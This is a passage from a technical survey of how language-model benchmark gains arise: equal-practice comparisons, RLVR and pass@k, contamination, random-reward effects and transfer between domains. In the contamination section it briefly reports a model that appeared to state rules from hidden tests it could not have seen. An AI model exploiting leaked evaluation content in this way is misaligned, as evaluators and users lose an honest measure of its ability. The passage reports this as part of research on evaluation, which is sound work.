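τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, it rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed, on average, on the order of 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the biggest outlier, a question-answering test called NQ-Open, the average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

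The choice of benchmarks may have helped a little. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them after fine-tuning. Most of those models were very small.

They also applied principal component analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying factors that account for most of the variation between models, to the table of scores. The strongest factor accounted for 70% of the variance before practice and 86% after it. Among the Qwen models alone, it reached 93%. Researchers who combine many benchmarks into one index of ability rely on such a common factor, and unequal practice seems to be one of the things that obscure it.

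It would be easy to read too much into the 86%. The factor rises with pretraining compute, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Almost any test will rank a 14-billion-parameter model above a 70-million-parameter one, once both know what to do. Among models of similar size, the agreement was far weaker:

| Model size (parameters) | τ before practice | τ after practice |
|---|---|---|
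| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

With a τ of 0.28, two benchmarks still rank 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Someone comparing this year's 7-billion-parameter model with last year's will therefore get a much less consistent answer than the headline figure suggests. Measurement noise also matters more here, because the models' scores are closer together.

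τ also depends only on the order of the models. If practice halved every gap between them, a 10-point benchmark gain would shrink to 5 points, but τ would stay the same. The rise in τ supports the idea that unequal practice distorts comparisons, but we can't tell from it how many points of a gain came from practice.

### Practice without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose training each model on the benchmark's own questions instead, without the answers.

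The method has two stages, both using reinforcement learning. In the first, the model practises on a single question with a known answer. This teaches it how to respond, for instance by working step by step and putting the final answer where the grading program expects it.

In the second stage, the model attempts each benchmark question 32 times. Training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. If a model answers £120 in 14 of its 32 attempts and gives no other answer as often, training makes £120 more likely, whether or not it is right. This stage doesn't use the answer key, so the model can improve only if its most common answers tend to be correct.

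Skipping the first stage can make training fail. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a small Qwen model that went straight to the second stage diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. It earned the full reward because the reward was based on how well its answers agreed with each other, but its accuracy was 25%.

Wang and Heckel used the method to re-examine models built on the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Various teams had trained versions of it to reason better, using fine-tuning or RLVR, and their published scores beat the base model's by an average of 27 points. After the base model and its trained versions had all gone through the two stages, the lead almost vanished, and the base model outscored several of the versions.

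The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which kept a consistent lead. Its developer had trained it on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong model can improve reasoning in a way that practice on the task doesn't.

Results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters were similar. On MATH-500, the base model went from 0.6% to 40.5%. The fine-tuned version scored 46.3%, compared with its published 50.0%, so the gap between them shrank from 49 points to 6. A model that can reach 40% when given only one answer probably could already do much of the mathematics but was failing to present its answers properly.

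The size of these reductions is uncertain because the comparison changes the test set-up as well as the amount of practice. Most of the "before" scores come from other teams' papers, with their own prompts and settings, while the "after" scores come from Wang and Heckel's runs. Running every model both ways in the same set-up would have been better. The small gaps after practice are a firmer result because they don't depend on the published scores.

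Models that practise on the test questions, even without the answer key, might improve only on those questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 in half. Each model practised on 250 problems and then took the test on all 500. Scores were only slightly lower on the half it had not practised on, so the improvement carried over to other MATH problems.

This kind of practice is also fairly quick. For a small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as running the test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large set of maths problems. But it doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement between answers is a poor guide to whether they are correct, and this rules out many of the benchmarks that matter most for current models.

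### Does practice reveal an ability or teach it?

The main objection to train-before-test is that practice may teach the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Practice and a general improvement in reasoning may overlap as the duplicates and reinforcement learning did in the earlier example, where either alone raised the score from 40 to 55 and both together raised it to 60. A new model with both would then lead an old model with neither by 20 points, but by only 5 once the old model had practised too.

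The equal-practice method always adds practice first, so practice gets all the credit for its overlap with general improvement, and general improvement gets the smallest share it could have. An evaluator who concludes that practice produced 15 of the 20 points may therefore be giving practice too much credit.

How serious this is depends on the benchmark. Wang and Heckel point out that the practice questions for MMLU were largely reading comprehension. Such questions can teach a model how to pick a letter, but little of the law or medicine that MMLU tests. Equal practice therefore mostly removed a distortion from the MMLU comparison, and the cloze results also support this conclusion.

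GSM8K is different because working through 600,000 maths problems is a good way to learn to solve them, so the older models may have acquired a skill that the newer ones already had. The newer models might have got it from similar practice or from a broader improvement, and their equal scores after practice don't show which. Recreating the lead in older models doesn't either, because it shows only that practice is enough to produce such a lead.

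One result suggests that practice doesn't create the differences that remain between models. Before any practice, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model predicted articles and questions from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78. However, both rankings must partly reflect model size, and the average τ was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

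The score after practice is best described as a measure of how well a model learns a task. In his blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang describes the change as asking "who learns this best" when every model has the same preparation. This score is useful to a firm choosing a model to fine-tune, but a firm that will use the model without fine-tuning needs the ordinary score.

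The two-stage method is attractive here because practice without correct answers should teach the model less. Such practice can still raise scores, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems and rewarded attempts at random. One version, saved early in midtraining, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 27 points. The rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so training must have helped the model make better use of something it already had. The effect was erratic, with half of the eight runs producing most of the gain. For some versions saved later in midtraining, random rewards lowered the average score.

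The same practice may widen the gap between two models if one developer has already trained its model on similar material and the other has not. In that experiment, a version of the model saved 5 billion tokens earlier, at the end of pretraining, gained 4 points on average from random rewards and almost 80 from rewards for correct answers. A small amount of midtraining on carefully chosen data had greatly changed how the model responded to training without correct answers.

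Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state that their method assumes the effect of practice saturates. If every model practises until more practice no longer helps, differences in earlier practice stop mattering. Older models caught up, which they take as some evidence that their practice sets were large enough. Long practice with correct answers is more likely to level out earlier preparation, but it is also more likely to teach the skill being tested, while shorter practice without answers teaches less and may leave the earlier differences in place.

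*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between training that teaches a model a new ability and training that brings out an existing one. A measure of this kind could help evaluators decide how much practice is too much.

### Memorised answers can survive the practice

Practice on a task gives every model the same experience of that kind of question, but it doesn't remove answers a model has memorised.

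This matters for the Qwen results, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen MATH-500. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a test released after the model, it reproduced none of the problems and got 2% of the answers right, so the missing MATH-500 text is unlikely to have been simply easy to guess.

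Wu and colleagues found that random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500 but gave no reliable improvement on newly generated calculations. They concluded that the training was helping the model retrieve answers it had already memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly found that the model became much better at completing the text of leaked problems that it got wrong before such training and right afterwards. Llama and OLMo models showed no such change.

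Mao and colleagues object that leaked questions can't be the whole explanation, since random rewards also worked on their newly generated problems. The two findings are compatible, because training without correct answers may bring out whatever a model has stored, which could be a method for solving the new problems and memorised answers to the leaked ones.

A Qwen base model and its fine-tuned versions share the same pretraining data, so the MATH-500 leak favours neither directly. But if practice helps both models recall a leaked answer, they will score the same on that problem even if one reasons better. The split-half check doesn't help, because both halves of MATH-500 had leaked.

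Wang and Heckel also tested the models on problems from the AIME. The 2025 problems give a cleaner comparison, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B couldn't complete any of the 30 when Wu and colleagues showed it the first 60% of each. But Wang and Heckel combined them with the 2024 problems, some of which the model could complete, and even 60 problems are too few to detect a small remaining lead.

Recent models have the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the pretraining data of base models. It also reports that on 9 of 63 tasks with hidden tests, Kimi-K3.1-Pro appeared to state rules from those tests that it could not have found in the instructions or its tools' output. The earlier Kimi-K3 did so on one task. Giving both models practice on similar tasks would not teach Kimi-K3 those rules, so any advantage they gave Kimi-K3.1-Pro would remain,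 and an evaluator could mistake it for general ability.

### Near-duplicates count as practice too

Equal practice can't separate a narrow training gain from near-duplicate matching. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on equivalents of half the MuSR items, and most of the benefit extended to the other half, for which the duplicates had worked as ordinary practice. If a rival model gets enough practice of its own, it will catch up on that other half, so the lead that disappears will include points from both narrow training and near-duplicates.

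Scores on held-out items do little to distinguish the sources of a benchmark gain. In the experiment with a small share of duplicates, neither Qwen3's nor Olmo 3's held-out score differed significantly between training on equivalents and training on verbatim copies.

A set of 600,000 maths problems very probably contains semantic duplicates of some GSM8K test items. Giving it to every model therefore also evens out part of the advantage from training on such duplicates, which may make the results harder to interpret.

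After giving both models the same practice, an evaluator who can search the new model's training data could measure the remaining gap separately on test items with and without a duplicate in that data. A larger gap on the items with duplicates would suggest an advantage tied to those items, from memorisation or close matching. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the evaluator would also need to compare models that had seen no duplicates of items in either group.

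Without such a search, giving every model the same practice splits a gain into two parts, each of which can have several causes. Suppose the new model leads by 15 points before practice and 4 points after it. The 11 points that disappeared may come from narrow training, near-duplicate matching and some general improvement that practice can replace. The remaining 4 may come from general ability, memorised answers and practice that the evaluator's data failed to match.

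### Large and closed models

The largest model in any of these experiments has 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 14 billion, and Wang and Heckel's main comparison used models with 7 billion or fewer. It isn't clear how the results carry over to frontier models, which have already had far more practice on far more kinds of task. A little extra practice might change almost nothing, or even lower their scores. In the 2025 study, the scores of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, fell after fine-tuning at the standard learning rate, and the team had to use a lower one.

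Outsiders can't run the comparison on many commercial models, because the companies don't release the weights and may not offer suitable fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame the provider for this, not the method. That may be fair, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to assess such a model.

The nearest substitute for fine-tuning is to put solved examples in the prompt. In their experiments, five examples per question raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Examples can show a model the expected format, but they can't make up for another model's months of reinforcement learning.

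A developer doesn't face this obstacle because it has the weights of its old and new models. It could give both the same practice and publish the new model's gain over the old one before and after that practice. For long software tasks, it would also need many practice tasks with reliable automatic grading, which developers already build for reinforcement learning.

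## Measuring how far reinforcement learning gains carry over

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, has produced much of the recent rise in scores on reasoning benchmarks. To judge how much of that rise is a narrow training gain, an evaluator needs to know what RLVR changes in a model and whether the gains carry over to other kinds of task.

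### What happens in a training step

Suppose the coat question is one of the training problems. The model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is £120 and 0 if it isn't. For a programming problem, the program runs the model's code on a set of tests instead. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

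advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how far the probabilities can move at once. The cycle then repeats with the next problems.

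When all eight attempts at a problem fail, each attempt's score equals the group's average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model most needs new ways of reasoning for these problems.

A reward of 1 doesn't guarantee a correct solution either. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked programs that had passed the public tests of three coding benchmarks. Between 20% and 67% of those programs were wrong, depending on the benchmark and the model. Training on such tests can therefore reward incorrect programs.

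RLVR may make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. It may also teach habits that help with only one kind of task, such as putting the answer where the grading program reads it, or skills that are useful elsewhere, such as noticing and correcting mistakes. If the model also becomes more reliable on unfamiliar problems, the gain counts as deep generalisation even though the model has learned no new method.

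### Counting problems solved in many attempts

One way to separate reliability from new ability is to compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is an invented benchmark of four problems, with the probability of success on one attempt and within 256 attempts:

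| Problem | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| C | 2% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 13.5% | 25% | 74.7% | 50% |

The ordinary score, pass@1, almost doubles, mostly because the model now solves problem A reliably. Pass@256 falls by 25 points because the model no longer solves two problems it used to solve occasionally, and it has gained only one. An evaluator who compared only the two pass@256 averages would miss that training made problem D solvable within 256 attempts.

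Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, testing open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones, and often reduces the range of problems it can solve.

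A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did better than its base model, however many attempts they were given. This agrees with Wang and Heckel's equal-practice experiments, in which only a model trained the same way kept a consistent lead.

When k is large, a model can reach correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting any given answer within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and for 5 of 6 from the AIME. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, though six AIME problems is a very small sample.

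Training also makes a model's attempts more alike, so 256 of them include fewer different approaches. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

For most users, a solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is useless unless there is a way to identify it. If training raises the probability of success on a problem from 1% to 90%, pass@256 hardly changes, but the model becomes far more useful.

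### Does RLVR add solutions or only concentrate them?

A mathematical argument supports the view that RLVR is limited by what the base model can already do. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, consider training that maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If the base model solves a problem with probability Q, the best possible trained model solves it with probability:

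aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of success by a. With a = 100, a base model's success rate of one in ten rises to 92%, one in a thousand rises to 9%, and one in a million rises to only one in ten thousand. If Q is zero, it stays at zero.

The theorem is correct, but it constrains real models less than it seems to. A language model hardly ever gives a sequence a probability of exactly zero, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. Many training runs, including several discussed here, leave out the penalty, and without it the formula sets no useful limit. The theorem also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on one problem can raise the odds of solving another by much more than a factor of *a*.

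Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply more directly to Yue and colleagues in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that pass@256 would fall under standard RLVR whether or not the model learned anything new. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated probability of success is already 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on a few favoured solutions, which can make it fail on other problems.

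Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH training set for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model with a one in a thousand success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

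The stronger evidence comes from changing the training. When Jinkun Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (Their version of the algorithm penalises wrong attempts even when the whole group is wrong.) They then designed a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), that concentrates training on problems the model seldom or never solves:

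| Test and model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, BBG | 75.6% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9% | 32.0% | 63.3% |

At 256 attempts, BBG's lead over the base model on the AIME is three problems out of 30, and its pass@256 on two other benchmarks was almost the same as the base model's. So the method mostly prevents the loss, and there is less evidence that it adds much. Training only on failed groups never rewards a right answer, so the extra solutions may come from steering the model away from approaches that don't work and towards others it already knew.

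Other studies partly support each side. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that RLVR leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged and improves performance most on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend the range a model can solve, but it also makes the model forget easy ones. The model forgets little on tasks outside the training domain, which would explain why pass@k sometimes rises there. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changes which outputs a model tends to produce, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project found that the range of problems a model could solve kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaued on others.

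Most of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters and fairly short training, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the much longer runs at frontier laboratories. New mathematical results are better evidence of those limits than the pass@k curves of small models.

### Conditions under which training extended ability

Nobody knows exactly what a real model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to show that a skill is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by training their own 100-million-parameter models entirely on generated arithmetic word problems. A program controlled how many operations each problem needed and what its story was about, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules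 out lucky guesses.

In pretraining, the models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then trained them using GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty levels. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL at every level raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On problems with more than 10 operations, pass@128 rose by up to 42% after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally but not reliably. Training on problems far too hard for the base model didn't bring the same gains.

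So RL extended ability when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were hard for the model but within its reach. Yue and colleagues saw no expansion of ability on familiar mathematics benchmarks, possibly because pretraining covers such problems heavily and had left little room for improvement.

The models also needed some earlier exposure to a new kind of story before they could carry a skill over to it. RL raised pass@128 by up to 60% when simple examples with the new story made up at least about 1% of the pretraining data, but it failed when there were almost none. Ni and colleagues reached a compatible result with small models that transformed strings of characters. GRPO helped with unfamiliar versions of the task only when they overlapped substantially with what the model had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found that midtraining on problems near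 the model's limit, followed by RL, beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems for the same compute.

This is good evidence that RL can train a model to do more than repeat stored solutions, at least when the model is small. However, a problem with 14 operations requires the same kinds of operations as one with 10, in a longer chain, so most of that improvement would still be a narrow training gain by the definitions used here.

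### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Wu and colleagues found that random rewards can raise Qwen's mathematics score, and Mao and colleagues found the same for OLMo 2. The rewards may bring out memorised answers or a method the model already had. Ni and colleagues cite similar gains, reported by Shao and colleagues in 2025, as a reason to doubt that RLVR teaches new reasoning.

Jinkun Chen and colleagues point out that these gains may also come from answer format. A typical grading program looks for the final answer inside a box. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. A short run of RLVR may therefore work partly by training the model to present its answers in the expected way.

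How much of the gain comes from better formatting depends on the model. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500 before and after RLVR on mathematics. The model's score rose by 8.2 points, with 1.2 from better formatting and 7.0 from fewer reasoning errors. Some of those 7.0 points could still come from more reliable use of methods the model already knew.

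The effect of ordinary RLVR also varies between model families. In tests by Ni and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 31.2% on MATH-500 but only 5.2% on PharmDB, a medical dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 1.4% on MATH-500 and 16.7% on PharmDB. Ni and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining. The two models aren't fully comparable, because the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned and had presumably learned to format its answers.

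A useful control is to repeat the training with random rewards and subtract the resulting gain from the original gain. The difference is the effect of rewarding correct answers. This effect could still be limited to tasks like those in training, but it can't come only from learning the answer format or from extra familiarity with the problems, unless correct rewards improve those more than random rewards do.

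### Training on the test itself

If RLVR raised scores by storing answers, a model would do much better after training on the test questions than after training on other questions of the same kind. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured the difference and called it the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG):

OPG = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

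The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and both scores are for the test set. In the supervised runs on the training set, the model learned from worked solutions.

| | GSM8K | MATH | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.4% | 68.8% | 52.2% |
| RL on the training set | 91.7% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| RL on the test set | 91.9% | 74.0% | 75.6% |
| OPG for RL | 0.2% | −0.1% | 0.5% |
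| Supervised, training set | 75.4% | 42.0% | 35.5% |
| Supervised, test set | 79.0% | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| OPG for supervised fine-tuning | 4.7% | 34.6% | 32.0% |

After reinforcement learning (RL), the model scored almost the same whether or not it had trained on the test questions. The most striking example is HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, where the score rose by 23 points but the gap between training on the test questions and not was only half a percent. Zihan Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with another RL algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on tests of medicine, logic and answering questions from several documents.

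They conclude that the benchmarks are weak. If having seen the test gives a model no advantage, the training and test questions must be so alike that a good score on "unseen" questions doesn't show generalisation.

Another reading is that this amount of RL doesn't make a model memorise answers. The model had about 25 chances to learn from each question, with five attempts in each of five passes. It never sees the answer during RL, and it learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. After training on the MATH test set, it still got 26% of those questions wrong. A model that had memorised them would have scored close to 100%, as Qwen3.5 did on MuSR items after Spiesberger and colleagues trained it on them verbatim with supervised fine-tuning. Training on the test set therefore didn't give the upper limit that the OPG assumes, and the gap could be close to zero even on an excellent benchmark.

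The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also less clear than it looks. On GSM8K and MATH, the model scored lower after supervised training on the test questions than before any fine-tuning, so something in that training harmed it. At both model sizes, the reported HeadQA score after supervised training on the test matches the score before fine-tuning to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

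The second reading seems better supported, and it helps separate memorisation from the rest of a gain. Points that a model gains equally from either set of questions don't come from memorisation. But the OPG can't distinguish narrow training from deep generalisation, since both would produce a gap of zero. The results also make it less certain that copied puzzles caused most of Olmo 3's ZebraLogic gain during RL, because practice on similar puzzles might have raised the score just as much.

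Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, support the same conclusion with a mathematical guarantee. Their method compresses everything a model learned in RLVR into a very small update, sometimes down to a single trainable number. An update that small can't store the answers to thousands of problems. If it takes C bits to describe and there are m training problems, then, with many attempts per problem and a probability of at least 1 − δ:

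accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

For example, with 100 bits, 10,000 problems and δ = 0.05, accuracy on new problems can be at most 6.4 points lower. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing SQL queries, the guaranteed accuracy was between 9% and 51% above the base model's. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the improvement didn't come from stored answers. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source, so it doesn't show, for instance, that training on SQL helps with mathematics.

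### A coefficient for transfer

Leech wrote in his review of 2025 that, after two years of attempts, it was still unclear whether RL on tasks with a verifier improves performance on tasks without one. In the discussion under the post, one reader disagreed strongly. Claude Opus 4.5 can explain a paper and propose follow-up experiments, the reader argued, and a model with only pretraining surely couldn't do this as well. Leech accepted that much and said he hardly ever used a model without RL. To make the disagreement testable, he proposed a ratio:

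transfer coefficient = normalised gain on untrained tasks / normalised gain on trained tasks

Leech guessed that less than 10% of the gain spills over to tasks without a verifier, where 100% would mean that untrained tasks improve in full proportion. Another respondent guessed that training on a neighbouring task takes 3 to 10 times as many examples to reach the same performance as training on the target task itself, for example when a model trains on olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer. The two guesses aren't directly comparable, because each further example usually adds less than the one before.

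Leech hadn't found an established coefficient, and the result depends heavily on how one normalises. A simple choice is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

The experiments of Yin and colleagues provide suitable scores. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR on 5,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on several other skills. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure open-ended conversation: a language model judges responses, and the score is the share of comparisons won. Taking MATH-500 as the trained task gives these coefficients:

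| Test | Before | After | Normalised gain | Transfer coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 0.29 | (trained task) |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.1% | 61.1% | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 0.27 | 0.9 |

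By this calculation, the spillover to conversation is around 90% or more. But the ratio depends heavily on which test is treated as the trained task. If it were OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics test on which the model gained only 2.6 points, the ratio for AlpacaEval 2 would be 6.3, or 630%.

It also matters that training began from a base model, because a base model can do badly in conversation for reasons that any practice at answering questions might correct. The improvement isn't automatic, since the Arena-Hard score fell after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations. But Leech's claim is about models that can already hold a good conversation, and they no longer have this early improvement to make.

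### Asymmetries between domains

It may be better to judge transfer against the gain from training directly on the target task. Yin and colleagues also trained the model on 5,000 conversation prompts, using a reward model trained on human preferences to score its responses. This raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 56.9 points and its Arena-Hard score by 52.9. RLVR on mathematics had achieved 45% of that gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard.

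In the other direction, training on conversation achieved 93% of the MATH-500 gain from mathematics training, and nearly the same improvement on HumanEval. It did less well on the hardest problems, with 4.0 points on the AIME against 6.6 for mathematics training. Mathematics and code improved under either kind of training, but conversation improved much more with conversation prompts and a reward model. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. If so, training on conversation also indirectly trains some of the skills that RLVR rewards.

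More training on verifiable tasks didn't close the gap in conversation. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model, used 46 times as many prompts as Yin and colleagues' own run on prompts from many subjects. It scored 11 points higher than that run on GPQA Diamond and 4 points higher on the AIME, but slightly lower on both conversation tests. Gains from the first few thousand problems may carry over very well, and gains from later ones hardly at all. If so, Leech's guess could be right for the additional RLVR that laboratories now do, even though it looks far too low for the first run on a base model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models differ in more than the number of prompts.

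Other studies found less transfer. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested separate skills, such as calculating, listing cases and finding errors, in models trained on mathematics. RL kept these skills more evenly balanced than supervised fine-tuning did, but neither improved performance much on tasks outside reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that the reasoning learned through RLVR helps much less with general question answering than with problems that have checkable answers.

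Gains can fail to carry over even within one domain. Zihan Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 problems that were similar in meaning, then tested them on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training problems. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the closest group, 5 on the third and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The smaller model's gains declined in the same way. With only 80 problems per group, that loss could be noise, but the steady decline in both models is less likely to be.

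Transfer depends on difficulty as well as subject. In the same study, models trained on hard MATH problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. Their average scores across all difficulty levels were nearly identical (78.6% to 80.1%), so a single benchmark score would have hidden the difference. Evaluators measuring transfer should therefore report gains separately by difficulty and by distance from the training problems.

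### What would test the ten per cent guess

A fair test would start with a model that is already good at conversation and whose training data is public. Researchers would give it more RLVR on a known list of tasks, then measure its gains on new problems of the same kind and on tasks without a verifier, such as planning an experiment or explaining a proof. People would judge the answers to the unverifiable tasks without knowing which version of the model wrote them. A copy trained for just as long with random rewards would show how much improvement comes from the extra training alone. Another copy trained directly on the unverifiable tasks would show how much improvement is possible.

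Such a test would need many judgements. Suppose the normalised gain on the trained tasks is 0.3 and the model wins half its comparisons on the other tasks before training. A spillover of 10% would raise that win rate by only 1.5 points. Detecting a difference that small at two standard errors would take about 9,000 independent comparisons for each version of the model. Judging both versions on the same prompts would reduce that number.

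For commercial models, the larger obstacle is that outsiders don't know which tasks the companies use for RL. Leech himself pointed out that without a list, nobody can say which tasks belong in the denominator. Olmo 3's developers have published their RL prompts, and many academic projects train models on MATH or GSM8K, but these projects are small compared with a frontier training run.

Companies occasionally deny training a model on a particular task. One reader offered Claude's improvement at Pokémon games as an example of transfer. Leech replied that he assumes developers train on any widely discussed benchmark unless they explicitly deny it. Another reader pointed out that, according to the page for Claude's public Pokémon stream, Claude has never been trained on any Pokémon game, and Leech accepted this. Claude could still have been trained on other games, so the improvement could be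 a narrow gain from similar tasks.

Leech and his readers disagreed more about how widely the effects of RLVR generalise than about what it teaches. One reader suggested that models learn to write notes that don't confuse them later, and to follow routines such as reading the documentation before writing code and running tests afterwards. Leech added backtracking, and agreed that such habits could be useful in many kinds of work. But he doubted that RLVR produces the much larger generalisation that people had hoped for or feared a year earlier.

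## Testing on problems unlike the training data

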